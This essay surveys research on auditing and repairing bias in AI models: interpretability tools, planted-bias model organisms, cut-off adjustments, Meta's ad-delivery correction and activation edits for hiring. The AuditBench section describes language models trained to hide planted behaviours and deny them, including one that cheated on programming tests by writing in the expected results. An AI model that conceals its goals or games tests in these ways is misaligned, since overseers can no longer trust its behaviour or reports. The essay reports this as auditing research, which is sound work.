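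To test this more generally, the researchers measured what the tools' scores depended on in 80 of the car models. For the logit lens, which fact it was scoring explained 47% of the variation in scores, and whether that fact was in the rule explained only another 2%. For RelP, the figures were 3% and 56%.

An auditor who finds that a language model represents a loan applicant's sex has no evidence yet that sex affects the decision. If the application refers to the applicant as "she", the model will almost certainly represent her sex, if only to use the right pronoun in its reply.

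Zhong and colleagues also gave an AI coding agent about 25 hours and $600 of computing credits to build a better auditor. The agent tried 78 versions. The best was one or two points more accurate than RelP, and the agent found no new source of information inside the models.

### Planted biases in a medical model

In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) planted demographic biases in Llama 3.1 8B, using multiple-choice questions from medical exams. A model organism is a model with a planted behaviour. They trained many versions with different methods and settings, and kept the 163 that had clearly acquired one of three biases. The table gives the standard a version had to meet on test questions to be kept, and how often its reasoning openly used the bias when it gave a biased answer.

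| Planted bias | Versions audited | Biased answers for the target group | Biased answers for other patients | Reasoning stated the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower doses for Asian patients | 61 | at least 60% | at most 30% | 79% |
| Rheumatoid arthritis diagnosed in women | 59 | at least 75% | at most 5% | 44% |
| Aggressive treatment for young patients | 43 | at least 60% | at most 30% | 9% |

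The training covered only the choice of answer, so it did not specify whether the models should mention race, sex or age when the researchers later asked them to reason step by step.

The auditor was Gemma 4 31B, another language model. It began with ten answered questions, five of them unrelated to the bias, and then had up to 15 turns to ask the model questions and give it invented cases. The researchers made sure the biased answers were wrong no more often than the others, so the auditor couldn't find the bias just by looking for mistakes. A third language model graded each diagnosis from 1 to 5.

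With black-box access alone, the auditor did best on the race bias and worst on the age bias. The correlation between how often a model's reasoning stated its bias and how well the auditor diagnosed it was 0.79. Much of this correlation may reflect differences among the three biases, since the 163 versions share only those three. But a direct link would make sense, because an auditor can easily identify the bias after reading that a dose was lowered for an Asian patient on account of race.

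The researchers then offered the auditor honesty steering, a sparse autoencoder or the Jacobian lens, which is related to the logit lens and estimates how activations in a middle layer will affect the last layer. All three tools improved the auditor's diagnoses of the race bias, which the models usually stated openly. The auditor most needed help with the age bias, which the models almost never mentioned, but there the tools generally hindered it, and honesty steering lowered the average grade by 0.21.

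One audit shows how this happened. A model had chosen the lowest dose for a 35-year-old Asian man. The Jacobian lens displayed "Asians" and "ethnicity" near "dosage", "minimal" and "smaller", and the auditor correctly reported that the model was underdosing. Without the lens, the auditor had reported only unsafe departures from standard care. The average grade for that model rose from 3.44 without the lens to 4.44 with it.

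In the other, the steered model invented a prescription for lithium when asked about a patient on valproic acid. The auditor suspected a link between bipolar disorder and lithium, and in one attempt it used its whole budget on that idea. It never tested patients' ages, and the grade fell from 3.11 to 1.

Better questioning might have helped more than any of the tools. With black-box access, the auditor used only 3.4 of its 15 turns on average, and it never used all 15.

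### Why good clues go to waste

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) use the term "tool-to-agent gap" to describe how a tool can produce relevant evidence without making the auditor more successful. They planted 14 behaviours in 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B and trained the models to deny them. The behaviours include flattering users, favouring Russia's interests and opposing the regulation of AI, but none is a demographic bias.

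The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by current standards. It could make ten guesses at the behaviour, and the researchers counted an audit as successful if any guess was right.

| What the auditor could use | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation and honesty steering | 22.3% |
| Conversation and replies whose first words the auditor chose | about 35% |
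| The same, with a helper model that wrote many varied prompts | 51.6% |
| Conversation and plain text for the model to continue, with the helper | 58.0% |

The most successful tools worked without access to activations. They needed the helper because the auditor used the same techniques poorly on its own. In two thirds of the audits where the auditor could have given the model plain text to continue, it never did.

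White-box tools had mixed effects. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned a behaviour from documents about it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training to deny it. On models with the stronger kind, they lowered the rate by 3 to 4 percentage points.

Sheshadri and colleagues found that noisy tools distracted the auditor from questions that would have worked. Models under honesty steering, for instance, often confessed to faults they did not have. Sometimes the auditor missed the meaning of good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The sparse autoencoder showed features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A stronger auditor might have made the connection,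 so the gap may narrow as models improve.

### How realistic is a planted fault?

A planted fault may be easier to find from the inside than a natural one. Sheshadri and colleagues point to evidence that narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model's activations. A bias learned from millions of documents is unlikely to leave such a compact trace. It may also work through several proxies at once, whereas Pando's models each follow one exact rule about facts stated in the input.

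The training can also damage a model in ways that distort the comparison. Wang, Bau and Wallace re-examined 80 of Pando's car models and found that their scores on a test of general conversation had fallen to 86% of the original model's. Another language model could tell their reasoning on school maths problems from the original's about 77% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When Wang, Bau and Wallace planted the same rules with direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, the damage was much smaller.

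The logit lens had looked useless, perhaps partly because the models were damaged. Its results improved most on the models whose general knowledge and conversational ability recovered most. Changes in four measures of damage together explained 25% of the variation in this improvement, beyond what the rule's complexity explained. Damage can also make black-box questioning less effective. When the researchers asked one of the original models to explain a decision, it gave no explanation, perhaps because it had learned to stop after "yes" or "no".

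There is no simple correction for this. The Jacobian lens revealed more of the race bias in medical models with better medical knowledge (a correlation of 0.49), but it revealed less of the gender bias in models that conversed better (−0.40). These are only correlations, but they are a good reason not to trust a ranking of tools based on faults planted in only one way.

### Race in hospital notes

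Ahsan and Wallace studied a bias that nobody had planted. They gave hospital discharge summaries to two sizes of Gemma 2 and looked for the sparse autoencoder feature that best predicted whether a patient was Black or white. Only 4.3% of the notes mentioned race. In both models the best feature responded, as expected, to phrases such as "African American", and in the smaller model also to conditions more common among Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy. But it also responded to cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration.

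The researchers tested whether the feature could affect a decision by amplifying it while the models judged whether each of 500 patients might become belligerent. The share of patients judged to be at risk rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Amplifying a feature for white patients changed the share by −1 and 9 points, respectively. The prompt required the models to begin by stating the patient's race, and they usually did, but they never mentioned race in the reasoning that followed.

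This is strong evidence that the models link Black patients with violence, and that their stated reasoning can hide it. It doesn't show how biased they are in ordinary use, because no hospital would amplify the feature. To test that, Ahsan and Wallace wrote "African-American" or "white" into otherwise identical cases and asked the models about the risk of a condition or the need for pain medication. Race made a statistically significant difference in all five combinations of model and task they report. The difference did not always disadvantage Black patients, since the smaller model was more likely to give them pain medication.

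The researchers then measured how much seven race-related features in the smaller model and nine in the larger one contributed to these answers. The features contributed little, and switching them off barely changed the answers. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in realistic cases a model's representation of race may be spread out and mixed with medical concepts. So the sparse autoencoder exposed a disturbing association, but the matched pairs detected the bias in these tasks, and the features explained little of it.

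### A bias that a simple swap missed

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, report the best case for looking inside. They asked four language models to judge whether 1,000 loan applicants from a German dataset were good or bad credit risks. For the black-box test, they changed the applicant's stated gender. For the white-box test, they left the gender unknown and changed the activations $h$ instead:

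$$h' = (h - \rho\,\hat{v}) + \lambda v$$

Here $v$ is a steering vector for gender, which the researchers obtained from sentences full of gender stereotypes, and $\hat{v}$ is the same vector scaled to length one. Subtracting $\rho\,\hat{v}$ removes any gender signal the application already carries. They then varied $\lambda$ from −1 (masculine) to 1 (feminine) and fitted a straight line to the predicted probability of bad credit. The slope is the bias score.

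For Llama 3.1 8B, the two tests disagreed. Changing the stated gender made a difference of less than one percentage point, but the slope under steering was about five. To find out which result was more realistic, Cyberey and colleagues replaced the stated gender with first names, chosen from US birth records by how often parents gave them to girls. The table shows the results in percentage points, where a negative number means the model predicted bad credit less often for women.

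| Model | Steering | Stated gender | Strongly gendered names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −5.11 | −0.69 | −4.26 |
| Ministral 8B | −2.36 | −1.16 | −2.94 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.17 | −1.30 | −0.91 |
| Fin-Llama3 8B | −3.66 | +1.10 | −1.84 |

The results with names confirmed that Llama 3.1 favoured women. They also matched the steering result for the direction of the bias in Fin-Llama3, a model trained further on financial text. The sizes of the biases are harder to compare, because the steering score covers only the change from neutral to fully feminine, while the other scores compare women with men.

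Steering therefore exposed a weakness in the simpler test. But testing with names exposed it too and required only black-box access, and economists were already testing employers this way in 2003. An auditor who started with names could have found this bias without access to the activations.

Results obtained with names depend heavily on which names are chosen. When the researchers included names that were slightly less strongly associated with one gender, the result for Llama 3.1 changed from −4.26 to −1.26. Adding names also altered how much other facts, such as savings and length of employment, influenced the predictions. The share of variation due to any one fact shifted by up to 0.07, compared with 0.01 under steering. This is good evidence that steering isolates gender better than names do.

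A courtroom task in the same study shows why the confirming test matters. The models decided whether to convict a defendant based on a short statement in either African American or mainstream English. The table shows how the conviction rate of Saul 7B, a model trained on legal texts, changed when the researchers signalled in different ways that the defendant was Black.

| Signal | Change in conviction rate (percentage points) |
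|---|---|
| Steering, with a vector from examples of the two dialects | +19.7 |
| Steering, with a vector from texts written in different racial identities | +4.6 |
| Changing the dialect of the statement | +2.9 |
| Stating the defendant's race | −14.7 |

Saul 7B may react differently to race when the text names it. The dialect vector may capture informal language as well as race, which would exaggerate the 19.7 figure. The researchers didn't run a further test to settle this, though they had run one using names for credit. An auditor who reported only the 19.7 could badly overstate how much race would affect the model's treatment of real defendants.

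### A more practical aim for the research

Some researchers who study the inside of models now have more practical goals. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda describes his team's shift to projects it can test on measurable tasks with today's models.

Sheshadri and colleagues tested tools that help an auditor find a model's hidden behavior. One of the two strongest white-box tools they tried was the activation oracle, which translates activations into written descriptions. For one model with a hidden opposition to AI regulation, the auditor succeeded in 1 of 16 attempts with conversation alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with the oracle. It succeeded in 15 with varied prompts from a helper and no access to the activations.

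## Can a bias be repaired without knowing its cause?

Developers can repair some biases without knowing the cause. Partial knowledge may be enough, as when the manufacturer of the health-care model corrected the label without knowing why Black patients' care cost less. Some repairs require much less knowledge: developers can adjust a model's decisions, or swap the model for another, and then measure whether the disparity has gone. These repairs usually reduce the disparity they target, but they can cause other problems, and some create new unfairness.

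### A different cut-off for each group

Hardt and colleagues showed how to make an existing model satisfy equalized odds without retraining it. The developer needs the model's scores, each person's group and a record of true outcomes, but not the features, the training data or any knowledge of how the model works.

In the earlier bank example, groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, of whom 500 would repay. The bank approves only applicants with high scores.

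| Score | A, would repay | A, would default | B, would repay | B, would default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 350 | 50 | 200 | 50 |
| Middle | 100 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Low | 50 | 300 | 150 | 300 |

As before, a good borrower has a 70% chance of a loan in A and a 40% chance in B. To satisfy equal opportunity, the bank can lower the cut-off for B and approve applicants with middle scores there too. Another 150 good borrowers in B then get loans, but so do 150 people who will default.

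Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates. No pair of cut-offs achieves this here, unless the bank approves everybody or nobody, so the bank has to make some decisions at random. It can keep its decisions for group B unchanged and, in group A, approve a random 55% of the applicants with high scores and a random 5% of everyone else. Without the random approvals of people with lower scores, which look absurd, the false positive rate in A would fall below the rate in B. The table shows the average results.

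| Rule | A, good borrowers approved | A, defaulters approved | B, good borrowers approved | B, defaulters approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same cut-off for both groups | 350 | 50 | 200 | 50 |
| Equal opportunity | 350 | 50 | 350 | 200 |
| Equalized odds | 200 | 50 | 200 | 50 |

The last rule satisfies equalized odds exactly, but nobody in B is better off, and 150 fewer good borrowers in A get a loan. It is also the cheapest way for the bank to satisfy equalized odds with these scores if a default costs the bank between one and four times as much as turning away a good borrower.

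This happens because an adjustment can't add information to the scores. A group's ROC curve plots its true positive rate against its false positive rate at every possible cut-off. The bank can reach points below a group's curve by making some decisions at random, but it can't reach points above it. Equalized odds requires the same point for every group, so the best true positive rate the bank can achieve at any false positive rate is the one on the lowest curve. Hardt and colleagues write that the model must classify everyone "as poorly as the hardest group".

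They estimated the cost with 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, which predicted default less accurately for minority groups than for White people. They assumed a loan is profitable if the borrower has at least an 82% chance of not defaulting. A lender that used one cut-off for everyone would make 99.3% of the maximum profit, compared with 92.8% under equal opportunity, 80.2% under equalized odds and 69.8% if it had to approve the same share of every racial group.

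Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in shifting the burden of the model's errors to the lender. Under a single cut-off, those errors harm a group whose members are hard to assess. If the lender loses money instead, it has a reason to collect better data, which applicants can't do for themselves. That argument is convincing for equal opportunity, but less so for equalized odds, where the adjustment may also harm good borrowers in the other group. The adjustment also relies on the recorded outcomes, so it would equalize the wrong rates if the bank's records wrongly listed many good borrowers in B as bad.

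### Choosing among equally accurate models

Separate cut-offs also require the bank to consider each applicant's group when it decides. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) explain in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* that doing so explicitly can itself count as discrimination under US law. A developer can avoid this by training many models that don't use the applicant's group and keeping the one with the smallest disparity.

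This is possible because training usually involves chance, for instance in which examples the developer sets aside for testing. Repeating the procedure can produce models that are about equally accurate but disagree about many individuals. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that an equally accurate but less discriminatory model almost always exists, and that companies should have a legal duty to make a reasonable search for it. In American cases about unequal effects, a plaintiff can already win by showing that such an alternative was available. (The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's 2026 rule weakens this argument for lenders under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.)

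Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, measured how much such a search might achieve. They used data on income, employment and mortgages, and three common types of model. For each combination of data and model type, they drew 45 samples of 3,000 people and trained 5,000 models on each sample. The gap in selection rates between White people and everyone else often varied by about 20% between the best and worst models, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5%. In most cases, a developer could therefore have chosen the model with the smallest gap and lost little accuracy. Across these and a second set of experiments, the researchers trained about 4 million models, which they estimate would cost about $165 on rented computers.

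A company could go on searching forever, so Hays and colleagues also propose a rule for when to stop. After training $t$ models, the developer calculates an upper limit on the chance that the next model will beat the best one so far:

$$\bar{p}_t = 1 - \left(\frac{t-1}{\alpha} + 1\right)^{-1/(t-1)}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the accepted risk that the limit is wrong at any point in the search, such as 0.05. The developer multiplies this limit by the remaining disparity, which is the largest possible improvement. If the best model so far has a disparity of 10 percentage points, the expected gain from one more model is at most 4.4 points after 10 models, 0.74 after 100 and 0.1 after 1,000. She stops when the possible gain is no longer worth the cost of training another model, and can show the calculation to a court.

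The real gains shrank much faster than these limits. After about 60 models, each new one reduced the gap by only hundredths of a percent on average, and in several cases the gains were tiny after fewer than 10. This keeps the search short, but it also limits how much retraining can help. Hays and colleagues warn that lenders often have hundreds of thousands of records or more. Models trained on that much data would probably differ less, leaving less to choose from.

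The 20% spread is also larger than a developer should expect, because it is measured between the extremes of a very large set. In a more realistic test, Laufer and colleagues picked the model with the smallest gap from 100 candidates, then compared its gap on new data with the average for all 100. The table shows the results on the census income data for three types of model. Utility is the true positive rate minus a weighted false positive rate, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

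| Model and source of variation | Change in selection-rate gap | Change in utility | How often the choice was really the best of the 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, resampled data | −0.045* | −0.011 | 73% |
| Logistic regression, resampled data | −0.017* | −0.019* | 64% |
| Random forest, resampled data | −0.010* | +0.012* | 37% |
| Random forest, new random seed | −0.006* | +0.013* | 30% |

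These improvements are modest, from about half a percentage point to four and a half. On a smaller German credit dataset, where the initial gap was small, no reduction was significant. The search there found the best of the 100 models at most 1.75% of the time, hardly better than the 1% expected from picking at random. A company that searches in good faith may therefore reject a model that later turns out to be fairer, and Laufer and colleagues argue that it may be wrong to punish companies for this.

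They also examined two excuses a company might offer. One is that equal selection rates necessarily make a model less accurate. This is true only for a model that is already very good. Suppose 500 of 1,000 applicants in group A would repay and 250 of 1,000 in group B, and the bank knew which ones. It could equalize approval rates by also lending to 250 applicants in B who would default, which would raise the overall false positive rate from 0 to 20%. If utility is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, it would fall from 1 to 0.8. A real model that approves 70% of good borrowers and 10% of bad ones has a utility of only 0.6, so a rule with equal selection rates and higher utility exists in principle. Such a rule may be hard to find, because the bank doesn't know who will repay.

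The other excuse is that the search is too hard. Laufer and colleagues proved that finding the least discriminatory model is NP-hard, and nobody knows an efficient general method for NP-hard problems. But a company with full information about the population could efficiently get as close to that model as it liked. A duty to come close would therefore be more reasonable than a duty to find the least discriminatory model itself.

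A more serious limitation is that the search doesn't change the data or the prediction target. If the health-care manufacturer had searched among models that predict cost, it would still have had the wrong target.

### Meta's correction for housing ads

Meta, Facebook's owner, uses this kind of repair on a large scale. In 2022 it settled allegations of discriminatory advertising with the US Department of Justice and agreed to make the audiences for housing ads more balanced. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) describe the resulting Variance Reduction System and test it from outside the company in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*.

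The system compares two sets of shares. A group's eligible share is its share of all the ads of any kind that people in the target audience saw during the previous 30 days. Its delivered share is its share of the showings of this particular ad. The settlement defines variance as half the sum of the differences:

$$\text{variance} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{g} \left|\text{eligible share}_g - \text{delivered share}_g\right|$$

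If men and women each have an eligible share of 50%, but 40% of an ad's showings go to men and 60% to women, the variance is (0.1 + 0.1)/2 = 10%. For housing ads with at least 1,000 showings, Meta must keep the variance at or below 10% for 91.7% of ads by gender and 81% by race. It estimates race from people's surnames and postcodes.

When an ad's variance is too high, the system adjusts the ad's bids for different users. Meta ranks competing ads by multiplying the bid by the estimated chance that the user will respond, then adding a score for quality. Suppose Meta estimates that a man has a 2% chance of clicking on an ad and a woman has a 1% chance. Doubling the bid for the woman cancels the difference without changing either estimate. The system can therefore correct a skewed audience even if no one knows why the estimates differ.

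Imana and colleagues ran each of their ads twice, once labelled as a housing ad, which switches the system on, and once without the label. The ads were for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services. Each ran for a day on a budget of $20, and each audience contained equal numbers of Black and White people and of men and women. The researchers ran 36 pairs, half to measure balance by race and half by gender.

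With the system on, the variance by race fell from above 10% in all 18 pairs to below 10% in all 18, and to below 5% in 15 of them. There was less to correct for gender, where the variance was already below 5% in 15 of 18 pairs without the system. The researchers could not see Meta's eligible shares, so they estimated them from the average audience of the ads with the system on. This makes the system look somewhat more effective than it is, because those ads will tend to be close to their own average. But the change was still large. The audience for the hair-product ad was 60–65% Black without the system and about 43–44% Black with it, close to the estimated eligible share of 42%.

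The system had drawbacks for advertisers and users. With it on, ads reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12.02% more. In four of six comparisons for the hair-product ad, both groups saw the ad less than before. This is called levelling down, because the gap closes without either group gaining.

The settlement allows this because it counts showings instead of people. An ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman counts as perfectly balanced. The settlement also doesn't account for an ad's size. Using data on political ads, Imana and colleagues calculated that if Meta exempted the largest 19% of ads, which the race target would allow, about 79% of all showings could go uncorrected. They have no evidence that Meta does this.

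Meta has voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, but it seems to work less well there. When the researchers labelled the hair-product ad as a job or credit ad, its audience was 55–60% Black, much closer to the uncorrected result.

The researchers also tried a simpler repair, splitting the $20 equally among separate campaigns for Black men, Black women, White men and White women. In the vast majority of comparisons, this reached more people in each group than Meta's system did, and at a lower cost per person. Like Meta's system, splitting the budget doesn't require knowing what caused the skew, so the extra cost came from Meta's choice of repair rather than from not knowing the cause.

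### Instructions that fail and an edit that works

Developers who use language models for hiring often try an even simpler repair, telling the model not to discriminate. Earlier studies found that this worked. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether it still works on more realistic requests.

Researchers gave language models real résumés with names that signalled race and gender, and asked whether to interview each candidate. Every request included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short reminder of the law to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles. With little other context, interview rates for Black and White candidates differed by no more than about 2 percentage points in the four open models tested. The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of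 its culture from its careers page. With details about Meta, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, leading models at the time, developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

Small changes to the request had unpredictable effects. The gap disappeared when the researchers asked the commercial models to reason before answering, but returned when they also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Every significant gap favoured Black candidates over White ones or women over men. A developer who tested the instruction only on the simple request would have wrongly concluded that it solved the problem.

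Karvonen and Marks then edited the activations of the four open models. The edit has four steps, which they repeat for race and gender in every layer:

1. Make a steering vector from the average activations for texts about two groups, such as Black and White people.
2. Divide each number in the vector by how much it normally varies, and scale the result to length one. This gives a direction, $u$, that distinguishes the groups.
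3. Measure how far each group's average lies along that direction, and find the midpoint, $b$.
4. While the model reads a résumé, move every activation $v$ to the midpoint:

$$v' = v - (v \cdot u - b)\,u$$

Suppose the averages along the direction for race are 1 and 5, so the midpoint is 3. If an activation measures 4.2 along that direction, the edit subtracts 1.2 and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. After the edit, every activation measures 3 along that direction, so this value no longer differs between candidates. The researchers chose the midpoint because setting the value to zero had badly damaged the Gemma 3 models in early trials.

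The edit reduced the gaps to under 1 percentage point in most cases and under 2.5 in all. It also worked when the researchers removed the names and signalled race through membership of alumni networks from two historically Black colleges and two mostly White universities. This is impressive because they had calculated the directions from separate artificial texts that signalled race in other ways. The side effects were mostly small. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than half a point for two models and by 1.1 points for a third, but by 3.7 for Gemma 3 12B.

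Finding the direction explains only part of the bias. The gap nearly vanished when the researchers neutralized the direction, so the decisions must have depended on something it carries, probably information about race. This is stronger evidence than finding that a model represents race. But the edit removes this information wherever it occurs, so the researchers didn't need to know how the model used it, why a company description made the gap appear or why the gap favoured Black candidates.

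Karvonen and Marks did test one explanation. They suspected that phrases from Meta's careers page about wanting people from all backgrounds had combined with the instructions against bias to tilt the decisions. They deleted the phrases, but the gap stayed about the same. The repair worked even though this explanation had failed.

Such an edit is justified only if the decision should ignore the attribute. That is easy to accept for race in hiring, but removing age from the model that detects Alzheimer's disease from brain scans would do harm, because age is a legitimate clue. The method also requires access to the model's activations, which a company that rents a commercial model usually doesn't have. It may not always work so well, either. Karvonen and Marks cite an earlier attempt to erase race from two smaller models that removed only about half the bias and generalized poorly to differently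 worded requests.

### Repairs that create new discrimination

A repair can reduce a disparity and still introduce a new kind of unfairness. *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning* (Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra, 2022) calls this induced discrimination, which occurs when removing a protected attribute's influence changes the influence of other features associated with it.

In their example, loan clerks set interest rates based on salary and race, and a developer trains a model on the clerks' decisions but leaves race out. In our numerical version, the clerks charge applicants with an average salary 5% if they are White and 7% if they are not, and they ignore the neighbourhood. Half the applicants are White, and 90% of those live in wealthy neighbourhoods, while 90% of the others live in poor ones. Without race, the model can best imitate the clerks by using neighbourhood.

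| Applicant with an average salary | Clerks | Model trained without race | Grabowicz and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, wealthy neighbourhood | 5.0% | 5.2% | 6.0% |
| White, poor neighbourhood | 5.0% | 6.8% | 6.0% |
| Non-White, wealthy neighbourhood | 7.0% | 5.2% | 6.0% |
| Non-White, poor neighbourhood | 7.0% | 6.8% | 6.0% |

The average gap between the groups falls from 2 percentage points to about 1.3, so a test of outputs would show an improvement. But most non-White applicants still pay nearly as much as before, and White applicants in poor neighbourhoods now pay 1.8 points more, although the clerks never penalised anyone for their neighbourhood.

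The last column shows the researchers' alternative. The developer trains a model that includes race, which keeps the effect of race separate from the effect of neighbourhood. For each applicant, she calculates the rate the model would give if the applicant were of each race, and averages these rates, weighted by each race's share of the population. Here the rates are 5% and 7%. Race no longer affects the rate, and neighbourhood has no more influence than the clerks gave it.

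Methods designed for fairness can cause similar trouble. Grabowicz and colleagues simulated a case with no discrimination. The outcome depended on one legitimate feature, which was more common in one group. A second feature was also associated with the group but had no effect on the outcome. Some training methods that enforce equal results began to use the irrelevant feature, and relied on it more as its association with the group grew. This let them offset the difference that the legitimate feature created between the groups while still using that feature for accuracy. The researchers warn that such a method, if used in hiring, could penalize women with short hair because short hair is more common among men.

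Two other methods used the protected attribute directly to cancel the difference between groups. The researchers call this reverse discrimination because the original difference was legitimate. Both were also less accurate here than the averaging method. They performed relatively well in a different simulation, where the outcome did depend directly on the protected attribute. The same repair can therefore help or harm, depending on the cause of the disparity.

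On three real datasets, most of the fairness methods reduced the difference in selection rates more than the averaging method did. But they either used the protected attribute or changed the influence of at least one feature closely associated with it. People can disagree about whether that counts as discrimination, and someone whose goal is equal selection rates might accept it. Grabowicz and colleagues assume that past decisions gave the other features the right weight, which may not be true.

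Their method also depends on what the developer knows about the cause. If employers paid some applicants less because of race, a model that uses salary will pass on that discrimination even after averaging. The researchers would first correct the salaries in the same way, but the developer has to know that the salaries need correcting. The researchers recommend working out the causes with experts in the field.

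### Metrics, mechanisms and recurrence

How much a developer needs to know about the cause of a bias depends on what the repair is for. She can meet a metric without knowing the cause. Setting cut-offs by group, searching among models and changing bids, as Meta did, can all bring a disparity within a limit, if there are reliable records of the groups and of any outcomes the metric uses. Whoever sets the limit has to choose the metric carefully, though, because a company can satisfy a measure of how often an ad is shown while fewer people see it.

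Removing a mechanism requires a partial diagnosis. Karvonen and Marks had to decide that race and gender should not affect the decision and find where the model represented them, but they didn't have to trace the bias to the training data. The lender in the interest-rate example has to know that race affected the clerks' decisions directly. If she only deletes race from the data, she may replace one mechanism with another.

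Preventing a bias from returning usually requires knowing its cause. Hardt and colleagues' cut-offs depend on how scores and repayments are distributed in each group, so the bank has to recalculate them when its applicants change. An edit to activations applies to one trained model, and the next version will need new directions. Constant monitoring can partly replace a diagnosis. Meta's system, for example, repeatedly measures and corrects each ad's audience while the ad is running.

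But monitoring detects only the disparities that someone chose to measure. Suppose a bank trains a model on prejudiced loan officers' decisions, then lowers the approval cut-off for the group they mistreated. It may approve the right number of people from that group and still offer them smaller loans, because the model that sets loan sizes was trained on the same files. If the bank knew that the officers' decisions caused the bias, it could replace them with repayment records before training either model.

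## Is explanation necessary for responsible development?

Responsible developers often need to know where their model's training labels came from, but they can sometimes do without an explanation of how the model computes its outputs. For example, a bank that replaces prejudiced loan decisions with repayment records needs only the first kind of explanation. Much of the dispute about whether explanation is necessary comes from confusing the two kinds, or from assuming that developers, auditors and rejected applicants all need the same thing.

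### Interpretability as a means

Calls for interpretable models may mistake a tool for a goal, as Krishnan argues in *Against Interpretability* (2020). The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. In many cases, people want a model to be interpretable for the sake of something else, such as avoiding discrimination or justifying a decision.
2. Developers can achieve those things in ways that don't look like an interpretation of the model.
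3. Developers should therefore aim at the goals themselves and treat interpretability as one possible means.

The first premise seems right for developers. If a bank could make its lending fair without understanding its model, it would have little reason to regret not understanding it. The premise is less obviously right for rejected applicants, who may feel entitled to know why the bank turned them down even if the answer changes nothing.

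Good evidence for the second premise comes from two repairs that didn't require anyone to interpret a model. The manufacturer of the health-care model greatly reduced its bias in testing by changing the label, and Meta balanced the audiences for housing ads by adjusting bids.

But the premise is only that other means exist, and they may be less reliable. A matched-pair test would have exposed the asthma fault in the pneumonia model only if somebody had thought to run it, while doctors who suspected nothing could see the fault in the graphs. Rudin's case for readable models draws on this advantage, and Krishnan's argument doesn't remove it, so explanation could still be the best tool available even if it isn't necessary.

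Krishnan also objects that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so nobody can check whether a technical feature provides it. Pedeferri (2021), in a summary also called *Against Interpretability*, writes that a person might want to understand the prediction, the inner workings that produced it, or the reasons that would justify it. A tool can provide one of these without the others. According to Pedeferri, Krishnan doesn't claim to have made a decisive case for abandoning the concept.

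### The case for more access

Casper and colleagues argue that an auditor who can only query a system cannot examine it rigorously. Their argument has four main premises:

1. Nobody can try every input, so tests of outputs can miss faults.
2. A model can pass such tests and still reason in a biased way.
3. When tests do find a fault, they give little help in repairing it.
4. Access to the model's internals and to development records helps with all three problems.

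The first premise is true, since twenty yes-or-no features already give 1,048,576 possible applicants, and a language model accepts almost any text. But this doesn't show that looking inside the model solves the problem, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to analyse large models thoroughly.

They give an example of what internal access might add. Suppose an auditor worries that a chatbot will flatter users by agreeing with their politics. Testing it in conversation would only show whether it did so in those cases. If no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether a user was conservative or liberal, the auditor would have stronger evidence that the model doesn't tailor its answers in this way.

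That reasoning is sound, but it will rarely reassure anyone, because a capable model will almost certainly represent what users say about their politics, whether or not this affects its answers. If an auditor finds no such representation, the auditor's classifier may just have been too weak to detect it.

The second premise matters most when the developer knows how the model will be tested. If a lender expects auditors to swap applicants' names, it can train its model to ignore names without changing how postcode affects the model's decisions. Auditors could discover this from training records, and might also discover it by changing the postcode in a test.

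For the third premise, Casper and colleagues point out that the main way to repair a model after a black-box test is to train it on the cases it got wrong, which may leave the underlying problem in place. They cite studies in which further training on a few harmful examples almost entirely undid the safety measures in large language models. Querying a system also doesn't show which part of it caused a behavior. If a chatbot refuses to discuss one religion but not another, the cause may be the model or a separate filter that blocks certain words, and each would need a different fix.

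Even so, "little help" understates what well-designed experiments can show. Ali and colleagues needed only an advertiser's account to show that Facebook's software was classifying the pictures in ads. In the later experiments with planted biases, most tools for reading a model's internals added little to what the auditor could learn from its answers, and some distracted the auditor. The best evidence for the premise is from hiring, where written instructions against bias failed but Karvonen and Marks's edit to the activations worked.

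The fourth premise combines two kinds of access that have had quite different levels of success. The case for development records is stronger. If a company hired an unrepresentative group of people to rate a model's answers, the records suggest which biases to test for. Reports of the company's own tests show an auditor what the company hasn't tested. An auditor who has the model from before and after a repair, and the data the developer used to make the repair, can check what changed.

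All of this concerns outsiders, since a developer who trained a model already has its parameters, data and code. But a bank that rents a language model from another company may have no more access than an outside auditor, even though it's responsible for its lending decisions. If its tests reveal a bias that better instructions don't remove, it may have to switch models or ask the provider to fix this one.

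### Why outputs are still the minimum

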